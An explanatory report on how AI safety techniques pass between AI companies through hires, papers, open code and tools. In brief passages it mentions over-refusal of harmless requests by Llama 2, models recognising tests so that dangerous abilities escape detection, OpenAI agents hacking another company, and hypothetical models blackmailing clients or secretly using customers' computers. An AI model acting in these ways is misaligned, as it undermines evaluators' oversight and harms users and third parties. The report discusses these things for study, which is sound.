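Geoffrey Irving has researched AI debate at three employers. At OpenAI in 2018, he, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, hoping that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend. In 2023 Irving and colleagues at DeepMind published a version in which an honest debater needs much less computing power to win. By 2025 he was at the UK AI Security Institute and had co-written a sketch of how debate could support the case that a system is safe.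 DeepMind is not known to have trained a product with debate, so even a persistent advocate may get a technique tested but not adopted.

John Schulman's move had much less visible effect. Schulman, another OpenAI founder, was the lead author of a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each round of training can change a model. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. Schulman joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later. Anthropic already knew PPO from a clear paper and public code, and had used it to train its April 2022 assistant more than two years before he arrived.

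Andrea Vallone's experience would have been harder to get from a paper. Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how a model should respond when a user seems distressed or too emotionally dependent on it. Vallone described this as a question with "almost no established precedents". Someone who has spent a year on it will have seen many cases where a reasonable-looking rule made things worse. Even so, it would be hard to show that the hire changed Claude's behaviour, because every chatbot company was under pressure to deal with the same problem.

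The effect of a hire is easier to see when a company credits individuals. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Carlsmith had written long reports on whether AI systems might seek power or only pretend to share their developers' aims. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 and credited Carlsmith in the acknowledgements with significant parts of many sections. But Carlsmith came from a charitable funder, so this move shows how ideas enter a company from outside the industry, not how they pass between rivals.

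### Changes in OpenAI's safety leadership

Eight leaders have left OpenAI's safety-focused teams in recent years, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026). Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, and news of Heidecke's departure came in July 2026. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety.

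Glaese took expertise from DeepMind to OpenAI. Under the name Amelia Glaese, she was first author of DeepMind's Sparrow paper. At OpenAI she was the last-named author of a 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about the company's written safety policies before it answers. DeepMind also used written rules to train Sparrow, but people and a reward model applied them, while OpenAI's model learns to apply the policies itself.

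The resemblance suggests that Glaese's experience with rules was useful at OpenAI, but doesn't prove that she brought the idea. Anthropic had been publishing work on training with written principles since 2022, and OpenAI's researchers could have read it. OpenAI had also developed rule-based rewards, which Heidecke worked on. In this method, a model checks an answer against short written statements, and the results count towards the reward in training.

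Weng, Schulman and Vallone were among Heidecke's coauthors on the 2024 paper about rule-based rewards. Schulman and Vallone later worked at Anthropic, and Weng co-founded Thinking Machines, so within two years at least two other companies had employed people who had worked on the method. The method was a variation on something Anthropic already did.

Safety researchers can also move into other kinds of work. Axios cited a report by The Information that Weng, a former head of safety, was next rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. This is capability research rather than safety research, although someone with her background may notice dangers that colleagues miss.

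### What insiders know that outsiders do not

How much a new colleague can add depends on what employees know that isn't public. In the Redwood Research essay *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders estimated how far ahead an outside safety researcher would have to see public and semi-public information for it to be as useful as a job inside a leading AI company. Their answer was about 2.5 months, close to the median guess of the company employees they had asked.

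The most valuable private knowledge that researchers take to a new employer is probably about safety practice. They know which methods their old company used to train a model's behaviour, what went wrong and how the team fixed it. Companies reveal very little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders also know little about how companies combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. This could matter a great deal, because one kind of training may undo the other. Employees also learn how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which nobody treats as a secret but is hard to judge from outside.

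Knowledge of what new models can do came next. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders thought this advantage had shrunk by the time they wrote, because competition was making companies release models sooner. They expected it to grow again if one company got clearly ahead and could keep its best models for its own research.

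Buck and Anders put algorithms and model designs last. Models with public weights were not far behind private ones, which suggested to them that companies had few large secrets of this kind. One exception was the rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. Another was training models to reason in words. OpenAI was secretive about this, though Buck and Anders had heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew.

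The 2.5-month figure measures how useful the information is to someone who wants AI to go well and already talks regularly to company researchers. A competitor trying to reproduce a training method would value the same facts differently. A detail about how to keep training stable might save it weeks of work but barely help a safety researcher understand risk. The figure is also an average of very different cases. The capabilities of an unreleased model become public on launch day, while a company's methods for training character may stay private for years.

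The ranking is still informative. If Buck and Anders are right, a researcher from a rival has more unpublished knowledge to share about safety practice than about any other area. The new employer might also be most willing to listen on this subject, since every developer has to stop its models from misbehaving.

Recruits bring more than information. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit others. Recruiting may be especially important for a technique that depends on a team, because people who have worked together can rebuild a shared way of working that none of them could fully explain alone. After John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other members of the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts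 the shapes of proteins, soon followed.

### When a hire changes what a company does

In a study of patents, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found that hiring transfers the most knowledge when the firm is not tied to its established practices and the engineer works on something outside its usual business. They also found that moves within a country and between countries transferred knowledge about equally well. For AI companies, this suggests that a researcher who moves from London to San Francisco can carry as much knowledge as one who changes employers within the same city.

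These conditions fit the safety careers fairly well. Anthropic in 2021 was a new company with no established methods, and its founders shaped nearly everything it did. Interpretability was well outside DeepMind's main business when Nanda arrived, and his group became a leading producer of interpretability tools. Schulman, by contrast, joined a company that had already used reinforcement learning from human feedback for years, so bringing his best-known method there could change little.

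Leike's case fits these findings less well. His expertise was close to Anthropic's own, which should have made transfer less likely, yet he continued his research there. The findings concern new knowledge, though, and a company may hire someone to do more of what it already values. Such a hire adds people and attention to a subject but not a new technique.

The patent evidence also suggests a problem for safety, because a recruit has the most freedom to introduce something new at the edge of a company's work, while training the main model is at the centre. Many teams there depend on existing methods, and any change could delay a release. A new safety researcher may therefore start a productive research group quickly and still have little influence on the product. Irving's long work on debate is consistent with this. OpenAI said it put safety and research under Glaese because safety decisions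 require understanding what models can do. If this reorganisation works, it could also help new methods get from a safety team into a product's training.

### Contracts, lawsuits and secrecy between teams

The law delays researchers' moves between companies much more in Britain than in California. DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers in Britain to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which it pays their normal salary but gives them no work. English courts enforce such a clause only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Since 2024, California's ban on non-competes has also covered contracts that employees signed elsewhere. An English employer could still sue in England, so a researcher leaving London for San Francisco may face conflicting rules.

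A year of paid leave is long compared with the 2.5 months that Buck and Anders estimated. Much of what a researcher knew about unreleased models will be public by the time the new job starts. Skill and judgement last longer, although someone who has not run a large experiment for a year will have missed whatever changed. Non-competes are therefore better at protecting a company's current plans than at stopping a technique from spreading. They may also discourage people from moving at all, which data on moves does not show.

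Confidentiality agreements bind researchers wherever they work, but general skills are much harder to separate from a former employer's secrets in a researcher's memory than in files. A researcher who knows that an approach failed at OpenAI can steer colleagues away from it without saying why, and may not think of this as disclosure. California courts will stop someone from using a trade secret, but they will not bar them from a job just because the work would probably draw on one.

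OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and its exit documents said they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the policy in May 2024 after the terms became public. Such a promise does not prevent people from using a technique, but it may make them reluctant to describe how a former employer's safety methods failed, and researchers learn a great deal from failures.

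Lawsuits make companies more careful about what they ask recruits. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple is suing OpenAI over how it allegedly questioned candidates. Elon Musk's xAI also sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. Neither case is about a safety technique. The threat of a suit could still affect safety work, because a lawyer who tells new employees to say nothing about their old job is unlikely to make an exception for safety techniques.

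Secrecy inside companies also limits what people can take with them. Buck and Anders estimate that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive, but that still leaves a good deal the employee never learns. A safety researcher who tests finished models may not know which data went into them. If that researcher moves, the new employer gets a good tester but doesn't learn how the old company combined safety training with everything else. Putting safety staff inside research teams, as OpenAI has said it is doing, should give them more knowledge to take elsewhere, and gives the company more reason to restrict them when they leave.

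### Whether movement spreads expertise or concentrates it

When researchers who know a technique move from one company to another, the first move spreads the technique, but later moves in the same direction can concentrate it at the new company. Suppose ten people at company A know a technique and nobody at company B does. After the first person moves, both companies have an expert. The next eight moves change only how many experts each company has. If the tenth person also moves, A has no experts left unless it has trained replacements.

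Zeki's ratios imply that for every 220 people each company hired, Anthropic would have lost 10, OpenAI 39, Meta 73 and DeepMind 110. For the same amount of hiring, DeepMind therefore loses eleven times as many potential carriers of safety techniques as Anthropic. If safety researchers move as other researchers do, Anthropic has been taking in expertise from its rivals and sending little back.

The careers of prominent safety researchers are consistent with the general flow toward Anthropic. Leike, Schulman and Vallone all moved there from OpenAI, as Olah and other founders had done earlier. Schulman later left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, and Nanda joined DeepMind some time after leaving Anthropic. These are well-known people and not a random sample, so their moves can't be used to determine how large the imbalance is.

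Some of the imbalance is temporary. A company that has more than doubled its staff in a year has many new employees, and few people leave a job in the first few months. Axios and Nolan both mention another reason to stay, the attraction of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public. Once employees can sell those shares freely, that reason will disappear, and a company that has gathered many experts could quickly start losing them to other companies. The high turnover among central firms in Li and colleagues' network makes this more plausible.

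Having many researchers at one company has some advantages for safety work. Ten people working on the same technique can divide up the work, check one another's results and train newcomers, which may be impossible for one person at each of ten companies. But their departures hurt the companies they leave. A group that shrinks from 30 people to 16 may have to abandon whole subjects, and Axios notes that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. If the main danger comes from whichever company is least careful, an additional expert helps less at the best-staffed company than elsewhere.

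Universities used to partly remedy this, because their researchers could teach a technique to students who then went to many employers. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, says American AI research has shifted from universities to large established firms, affecting how knowledge spreads. When the leading experts in a safety technique work for companies, they mostly train their own colleagues.

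Some safety researchers now leave for organisations that deal with several companies at once. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton announced a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton argued that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, and that the public cannot push back unless it can see what the companies are doing. Other safety staff have left Anthropic without joining a rival. The newsletter Memorandum reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic’s safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public warning about global risks.

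An evaluator can spread a safety technique more widely than a rival company can. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI makes one competitor better at testing its models, while the same researcher at METR can build a test for several developers' models and publish the method. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and in August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. But evaluators see less than employees do. Benton could bring METR an insider's sense of where to look for problems, but could not share the private details of how Claude is trained, which belong to the area of safety practice that Buck and Anders considered most valuable.

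## Adoption from published papers, open code and released models

A company can also adopt a safety technique without hiring anyone who has worked on it, by reading the papers and downloading any released code or models. Meta adopted preference learning this way in 2023. Anthropic and DeepMind had both employed people from OpenAI's early projects, so comparing them with Meta helps to show how much those people mattered.

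### What Meta took from the papers for Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, including a chat version trained on human preferences. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists Meta as every author's employer, and none of them had co-written any of the eight preference-learning papers from 2017 to 2022. The title page does not list past jobs, so someone on the team could have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic without publishing on the subject.

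Meta's team adopted several techniques from its rivals' papers and credited them. It took the formula for training its reward models from InstructGPT and its reinforcement learning set-up from OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization. It also used Anthropic's context distillation, in which a model answers prompts that begin with a safety instruction, then learns to give the same answers without the instruction. Anthropic had reported that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

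Meta also used its rivals' data. It trained its first reward models on public comparisons while its own annotators were getting started. The public collections it lists include 166,353 comparisons from Anthropic and 189,958 from OpenAI. Meta kept Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons in the training data for its final safety reward model.

Thomas Scialom, who led the work, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that the papers gave the team "some intuition", but that nobody had published the details behind ChatGPT or Claude. He said Meta did not know whether it needed 100,000 comparisons or 10 million, which training algorithm to use, or how often to retrain, so it "had to reinvent the wheel". The papers were slightly more useful than he suggested, since Anthropic had reported retraining about once a week, and Meta also ended up collecting comparisons weekly. But Meta could not have learned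 from any paper how much data would be enough for its own models.

Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, about eight and a half times as many as it could get from Anthropic. Its reward models were still improving when it stopped collecting them. Public data was a poor substitute. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project picked the answer Meta's annotators preferred only 54% of the time on helpfulness and 53% on safety, where guessing would give 50%. Meta's specialised models scored 63% and 64.5%. Open Assistant's model was also much smaller, which explains some of the gap, but GPT-4 scored only 59% and 58%.

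Estimates of the cost vary widely. Nathan Lambert's *Llama 2*, in Interconnects, gives $25 million in one place and, after a correction, at least $8 million in another. Latent Space's *Llama 2* gives about $20 million. Even the lowest figure works out to more than $5 per comparison. In the 2017 experiments a comparison cost less than a cent, but people were judging pairs of short video clips rather than long conversations.

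Meta learned some things that a new colleague from OpenAI might have mentioned in the first week. Data from different annotation suppliers produced markedly different models. Many on the team had initially preferred to have people write example answers, and reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. The team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones. It stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons between answers.

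ChatGPT gave Meta the confidence to try the method. Scialom recalled that ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica, Meta's model for scientists, and that Meta then wanted its own version as soon as possible. Meta released Llama 2 less than eight months after ChatGPT, but almost four years after OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models. Anthropic and DeepMind had taken about two and a half years from that paper. The papers had been available all along, but Meta moved fast only after ChatGPT showed what the method could do. By then, the lack of experienced recruits does not seem to have delayed Meta much, although few companies could have spent as much on working things out for themselves.

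Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called it a tie 31.5% of the time. On a standard test, toxic answers fell from 24.6% before the chat training to 0.01% afterwards. Meta released the finished models and a long account of how it trained them, but Lambert found no sign that it had released the reward models or the comparisons. Another company could follow the account but would still need to buy its own data.

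### Direct preference optimisation

Two months before Llama 2, six researchers at Stanford published *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The paper showed that a language model can learn directly from comparisons, without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning that had been the hardest part of the method. This approach is usually called DPO.

DPO starts from the same goal as ordinary RLHF, a high reward *r* minus the drift penalty *β* × ln(*p* / *q*), where *p* and *q* are an answer's probabilities under the model in training and the original model. The argument then goes as follows:

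1. For any reward, there is a formula for the ideal model. It gives each answer the probability *q* × exp(*r* / *β*) / *Z*, where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the ideal model: *r* = *β* × ln(*p* / *q*) + *β* × ln *Z*.
3. Nobody can calculate *Z* in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts people's choices from the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so *Z* is the same for both and cancels out.
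4. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and training can adjust them until they predict what people chose.

For one comparison, with *w* for the preferred answer and *l* for the rejected one, the loss is:

−ln σ(*β* × ln(*p*<sub>w</sub> / *q*<sub>w</sub>) − *β* × ln(*p*<sub>l</sub> / *q*<sub>l</sub>))

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) turns the gap between the two terms into a probability. At the start of training, the model is identical to the original, so the gap is 0, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training has made the preferred answer four times as likely as it was and the rejected answer half as likely, with *β* at 0.1. The first term is 0.139 and the second is −0.069, so the gap is 0.208. The model now gives a 55% chance to the choice the person made, and the loss is 0.59. If the gap were −0.208 instead, the loss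 would be 0.80.

Training also gives more weight to the comparisons the model gets most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce incoherent text.

#### What a company no longer had to know

Reinforcement learning with PPO, the usual algorithm, normally uses four models at once: the one being trained, the original, the reward model, and one that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The model being trained also has to keep writing new answers. PPO has many settings to get wrong, as Anthropic's team had found in 2022. DPO needs only the model being trained, a frozen copy of the original and a file of comparisons. Running it is much like ordinary training on examples, which every AI company already knew how to do.

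The Stanford group tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, using comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The data the two companies released made it possible for a university to simplify their method.

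Other companies adopted DPO quickly. Mistral and DeepSeek both documented it in model reports in January 2024, about seven months after the paper. Microsoft's Phi-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 followed that year. Meta also switched to DPO, which, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), needed less computing power than PPO for large models and was better at getting them to follow instructions. Part of the speed must be due to ChatGPT, which had made companies want this kind of training, but DPO was also much easier to try because an engineer could run it in an afternoon.

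OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers use DPO on GPT-4.1 models, according to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026). This does not show that OpenAI uses DPO to train its own products.

#### What the simpler method still gets wrong

DPO depends only on the gap between two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then moves to other answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, the third of which the original model never produces. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time can score perfectly on a comparison between the first two, even though nobody has judged the third. PPO avoids this because its penalty rules out an answer the original model would never give.

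Meta ran into a related problem with Llama 3. It added a term to the loss to stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely, and it left formatting markers out of the loss because they made training unstable. The Llama 3 report describes both fixes, so later users could copy them instead of having to discover them, as a company with only the original paper would have.

Some developers have also gone back to having the model write new answers during training, a step DPO had removed, instead of learning only from a fixed dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, describes using this "online" DPO on both sizes of the model, though the larger one was trained with ordinary DPO first.

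### AI feedback at Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek

Human comparisons were still the expensive part, and Anthropic had already published a way to avoid many of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) described training an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to engage with controversial questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. The new one was supposed to refuse harmful requests and explain why.

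The training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, sometimes several times with different principles. The developers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on those choices and then use it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness.

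Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles and admitted choosing them "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way". They put the principles and prompts online.

In September 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested the idea in *RLAIF*, using PaLM 2, a Google model, to compare answers in place of people. They later extended the tests from summaries to dialogue, using Anthropic's public data. Evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from a model without preference learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of answers rated harmless compared with 76% for human feedback. The team kept the model as a judge but dropped the stage in which it criticises and rewrites answers.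 They mainly wanted to know whether AI could replace human labels, which they estimated cost about ten times as much as AI labels.

Google then used a version of the technique in a product. The first Gemini report, from December 2023, describes harmlessness training loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, with Google's content policies in place of Anthropic's principles. DeepSeek's V3 report, a year later, also names Constitutional AI. For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek used V3 itself to vote on answers and reported better scores on subjective evaluations.

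| Report | Judge | Principles | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Anthropic's models | About ten, published | Harmless answers that are not evasive |
| Google's test, September 2023 onwards | PaLM 2 | Short instructions for each task | Replacing human labels |
| Gemini, December 2023 | A Google model | Google's content policies | Harmless answers |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | The model itself, by vote | Not listed | Better answers to open-ended questions |
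| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | The model itself | Written rubrics for each kind of task | Tasks whose results are hard to check |

AI feedback is probably easier to copy from a published paper than any other form of preference learning. A company does not have to teach labellers what a good answer looks like, because the judge is a model it already has and the judge's instructions are text. Another company can copy the whole method in a day. It can also easily replace the principles, as both Google and DeepSeek did.

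### Sparse autoencoders and two papers three weeks apart

Preference learning came from one joint paper, but sparse autoencoders seem at first to have two separate origins. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, working outside the big companies, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Neither group could have done its work in response to the other's finished paper.

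Both had the same problem. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder takes the numbers inside a layer and rewrites them as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which it then has to rebuild the original numbers. Training minimises:

(rebuilding error)² + *λ* × (sum of the feature strengths)

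The second term penalises using many features at once, so each feature tends to represent something specific. Anthropic's team split 512 neurons of a tiny model into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. Cunningham and colleagues worked on small public models.

The two groups developed the same tool in parallel, but they were only partly independent because both started from the same published work. In 2022, Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explained why neurons might mix concepts and suggested this family of methods for separating them. That December, Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the September 2023 paper, and two colleagues published results from testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data. The basic mathematics is older and comes partly from neuroscience. Cunningham joined Anthropic after both groups already had the technique.

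DeepMind and OpenAI next adopted the tool from published papers, though their interest in it came through their own researchers. Their main 2024 papers on sparse autoencoders share no authors with either 2023 paper. But Neel Nanda had brought Anthropic's approach to interpretability to DeepMind, and Gabriel Goh, who was on OpenAI's team, had worked on interpretability with Chris Olah at OpenAI.

DeepMind and OpenAI also improved the tool, which is good evidence that they understood it. The penalty in the formula weakens all the features, including those that should be active. DeepMind's version, from April 2024, separates the decision to switch a feature on from the estimate of its strength. OpenAI's version, from June, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. OpenAI used this version to extract 16 million features from GPT-4 and released the code.

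By the start of 2026, the companies had come to different conclusions about how useful sparse autoencoders were. In 2025, DeepMind's group tested them on a practical task, spotting harmful intent in users' requests, and found that a much simpler method worked better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The group made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it released a new set for Google's Gemma 3 models that December. Anthropic used them in its pre-release checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI used them to find a feature behind the bad behaviour of models trained on wrong answers, but it was also training models with far fewer connections, hoping they would be easier to understand from the start.

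DeepMind's negative result is worth as much to other companies as many positive ones, and anyone could read it.

### Open libraries, released data and Petri

Many teams get a technique ready to use from a software library. TRL, which the company Hugging Face maintains, began in 2020 as a version of the method in OpenAI's 2019 paper and now includes DPO. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, used TRL to run DPO and copied nearly all its settings from Olmo 3, an open American model. It lowered the maximum text length, which cut the training time to a ninth and still left 87% of the answers complete. Each run took five hours on six chips.

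Reinforcement learning has been much harder to package for others to use. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's comparisons, using a well-known open library. Although the data, algorithm and code were all public, they could not find any prompt or setting that made it better than an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model with no preference training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues did not openly reproduce OpenAI's 2020 summarization results until 2024, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which lists more than 20 details that needed to be right. Several, such as how to mark the end of a text, are so small that a paper would normally leave them out.

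Released preference comparisons become outdated faster than code, because a better model makes different mistakes. The Apertus team took its prompts from Olmo's public preference data but discarded the answers and labels. Old data can still help a newcomer get started, as it did at Meta, but a company training a leading model needs a continuing supply of new data.

Tests are easier to share than training methods, because an outsider can apply them to a company's model without the company adopting anything. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open tool for finding bad behaviour in AI models. A person describes a situation, and an "auditor" model plays it out with the model under test, simulating users and tools. A third model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. Petri runs on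 Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open testing software, so a team that already used Inspect had little new to learn.

Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or not, which makes its results less reliable. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A company therefore learns less from a good Petri score than it would if its model could not recognize the test. Downloading Petri also doesn't give a company the skill to read the test conversations and recognize when one looks staged.

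### When the technique arrives without its safety purpose

A researcher who changes employers usually brings an opinion about what a technique is for. Readers of a paper can ignore its stated purpose, even if it is just as clear.

Hugging Face's Zephyr, from October 2023, is a clear example of such adoption. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues combined DPO with AI feedback and used no new human labels. Their comparisons came from a public collection in which GPT-4 had scored answers for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scoring left out harmlessness, the third part of Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless". The 7-billion-parameter model beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a popular test of conversation.

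The Zephyr team says in its paper that the work does not consider safety, and explains in its notes on the model that removing safety-oriented answers from the training data raised the test score. The team also warns in the notes that the model is likely to produce harmful text if asked. Anyone counting adoptions of AI feedback would still include Zephyr, because it uses the same kind of judge and training as methods designed to prevent harm.

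The DeepSeek-V3 report uses Anthropic's term, "constitutional AI", but measures success by how well the model answers open-ended questions. It does not list the principles DeepSeek used, which may have included harmlessness, so it is less clear whether the method was meant to improve safety. The effect on safety can be checked for Llama 2, because Meta described its safety comparisons separately and tested the model with and without them. Adding them made the model safer with no measurable loss of helpfulness, but it also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, including one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet.

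## Whether safety research travels differently from capability research

Hugging Face and DeepSeek adopted AI feedback mainly because it made their models better at answering questions. A technique that improves a product will spread for commercial reasons, whatever its inventors intended. It is less obvious what happens to safety techniques that don't increase sales. According to one economic argument, companies will share these more freely than capability research but develop too few of them.

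### Why a company might give safety research away

The argument is that a company gains when its rivals lack a capability but suffers when they lack a safeguard. If ChatGPT can't solve a client's problem and Claude can, Anthropic can easily show this and win the client. If ChatGPT blackmails a client, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare in every model, and the client may give up on AI altogether. Trying another model can also make up for a failed task, but not for a large enough catastrophe.

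Suppose five companies build AI models, and a serious accident at any one of them costs each of the five $1 billion in lost business. One company discovers a technique that cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point at any company that uses it. If only the discoverer uses it, it saves an expected $10 million a year, which is 1% of $1 billion. If the other four use it too, their accidents also become less likely, and the discoverer's expected saving rises to $50 million a year. It should therefore publish the technique unless secrecy would bring in more than $40 million a year of extra business. By contrast, a capability advance that wins customers from rivals stops winning them once the rivals have it too.

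The same spillover discourages companies from doing the research. When all five companies use the technique, the industry gains $250 million a year, but the company that paid for the research receives only $50 million of that. If the research cost $100 million a year, no company would do it alone, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay. The $250 million also excludes the benefit to people outside the industry whom an accident would hurt.

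These results depend on the public blaming the whole industry for one company's accident. One objection is that, from the customer's point of view, much safety research improves a capability. This research goes into deciding which requests a model should refuse, and customers notice at once when a model refuses something harmless and can compare it with a rival's model.

Companies may also gain from keeping safety research secret, which *On closed-door AI safety research* calls "safety hoarding". A company might win corporate customers by being the only one with a reliable model, or get a head start on complying with stricter laws. The essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) with people in the self-driving car industry, who saw safety knowledge as a private advantage. One interviewee called crash data "the new gold". This is consistent with the economic argument, because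 the public can tell which company's car crashed. If the public becomes equally good at tracing AI accidents to particular companies, AI developers will have less reason to share.

A reader commenting on *On closed-door AI safety research* pointed out that customers will pay for protection from everyday failures but not from catastrophes. Almost all the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a customer has little reason to choose a supplier whose models make one slightly less likely. If so, companies have a commercial reason to hoard only techniques that also prevent ordinary failures. The author replied that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate. A model that secretly used a customer's computers for its own purposes would cost the customer money and would also be a warning of something worse.

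### Safety's share of published research

If companies share safety research and keep capability research private, safety should make up a larger share of their papers than of their work. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the capability projects. That makes 10 safety papers and 8 capability papers, so safety is 20% of the work and 56% of the papers. If the company stopped publishing capability research, safety's share of the papers would rise to 100% without anyone doing more safety research.

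The share of a company's research that is about safety is hard to interpret. For example, in January 2026 an analyst counted 59 posts on OpenAI's website, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety, and the analyst fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share had fallen clearly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The analyst concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

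Critics found serious problems with the count. It missed Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company publishes much of its safety research, including the report on its tests of OpenAI's models. At least 15 posts were missing from a total of only 86, enough to change the trend if most were recent. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications. The analyst had already warned that the count gave a short post the same weight as a long paper, and agreed to produce a new version.

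One critic said that the leading companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, while many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful. This is one person's impression, but it matches what the economic argument predicts. It would also mean that nobody can work out from publications how much of a company's effort goes into safety.

Universities are a rough comparison, since they have less reason to hide capability research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies accounted for 383 of the safety papers and six American universities for 795. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.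 The companies' higher share fits the argument that they hold back capability research, but the difference is small, and they may simply do more safety research.

The companies published little about harm from products already in use. Persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and other high-risk subjects made up 4% of their papers and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies have the best data on these harms but the least reason to publish it, because it could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits. The economic argument concerns methods of preventing accidents, and a company gains much less from publishing evidence that its own product is hurting people.

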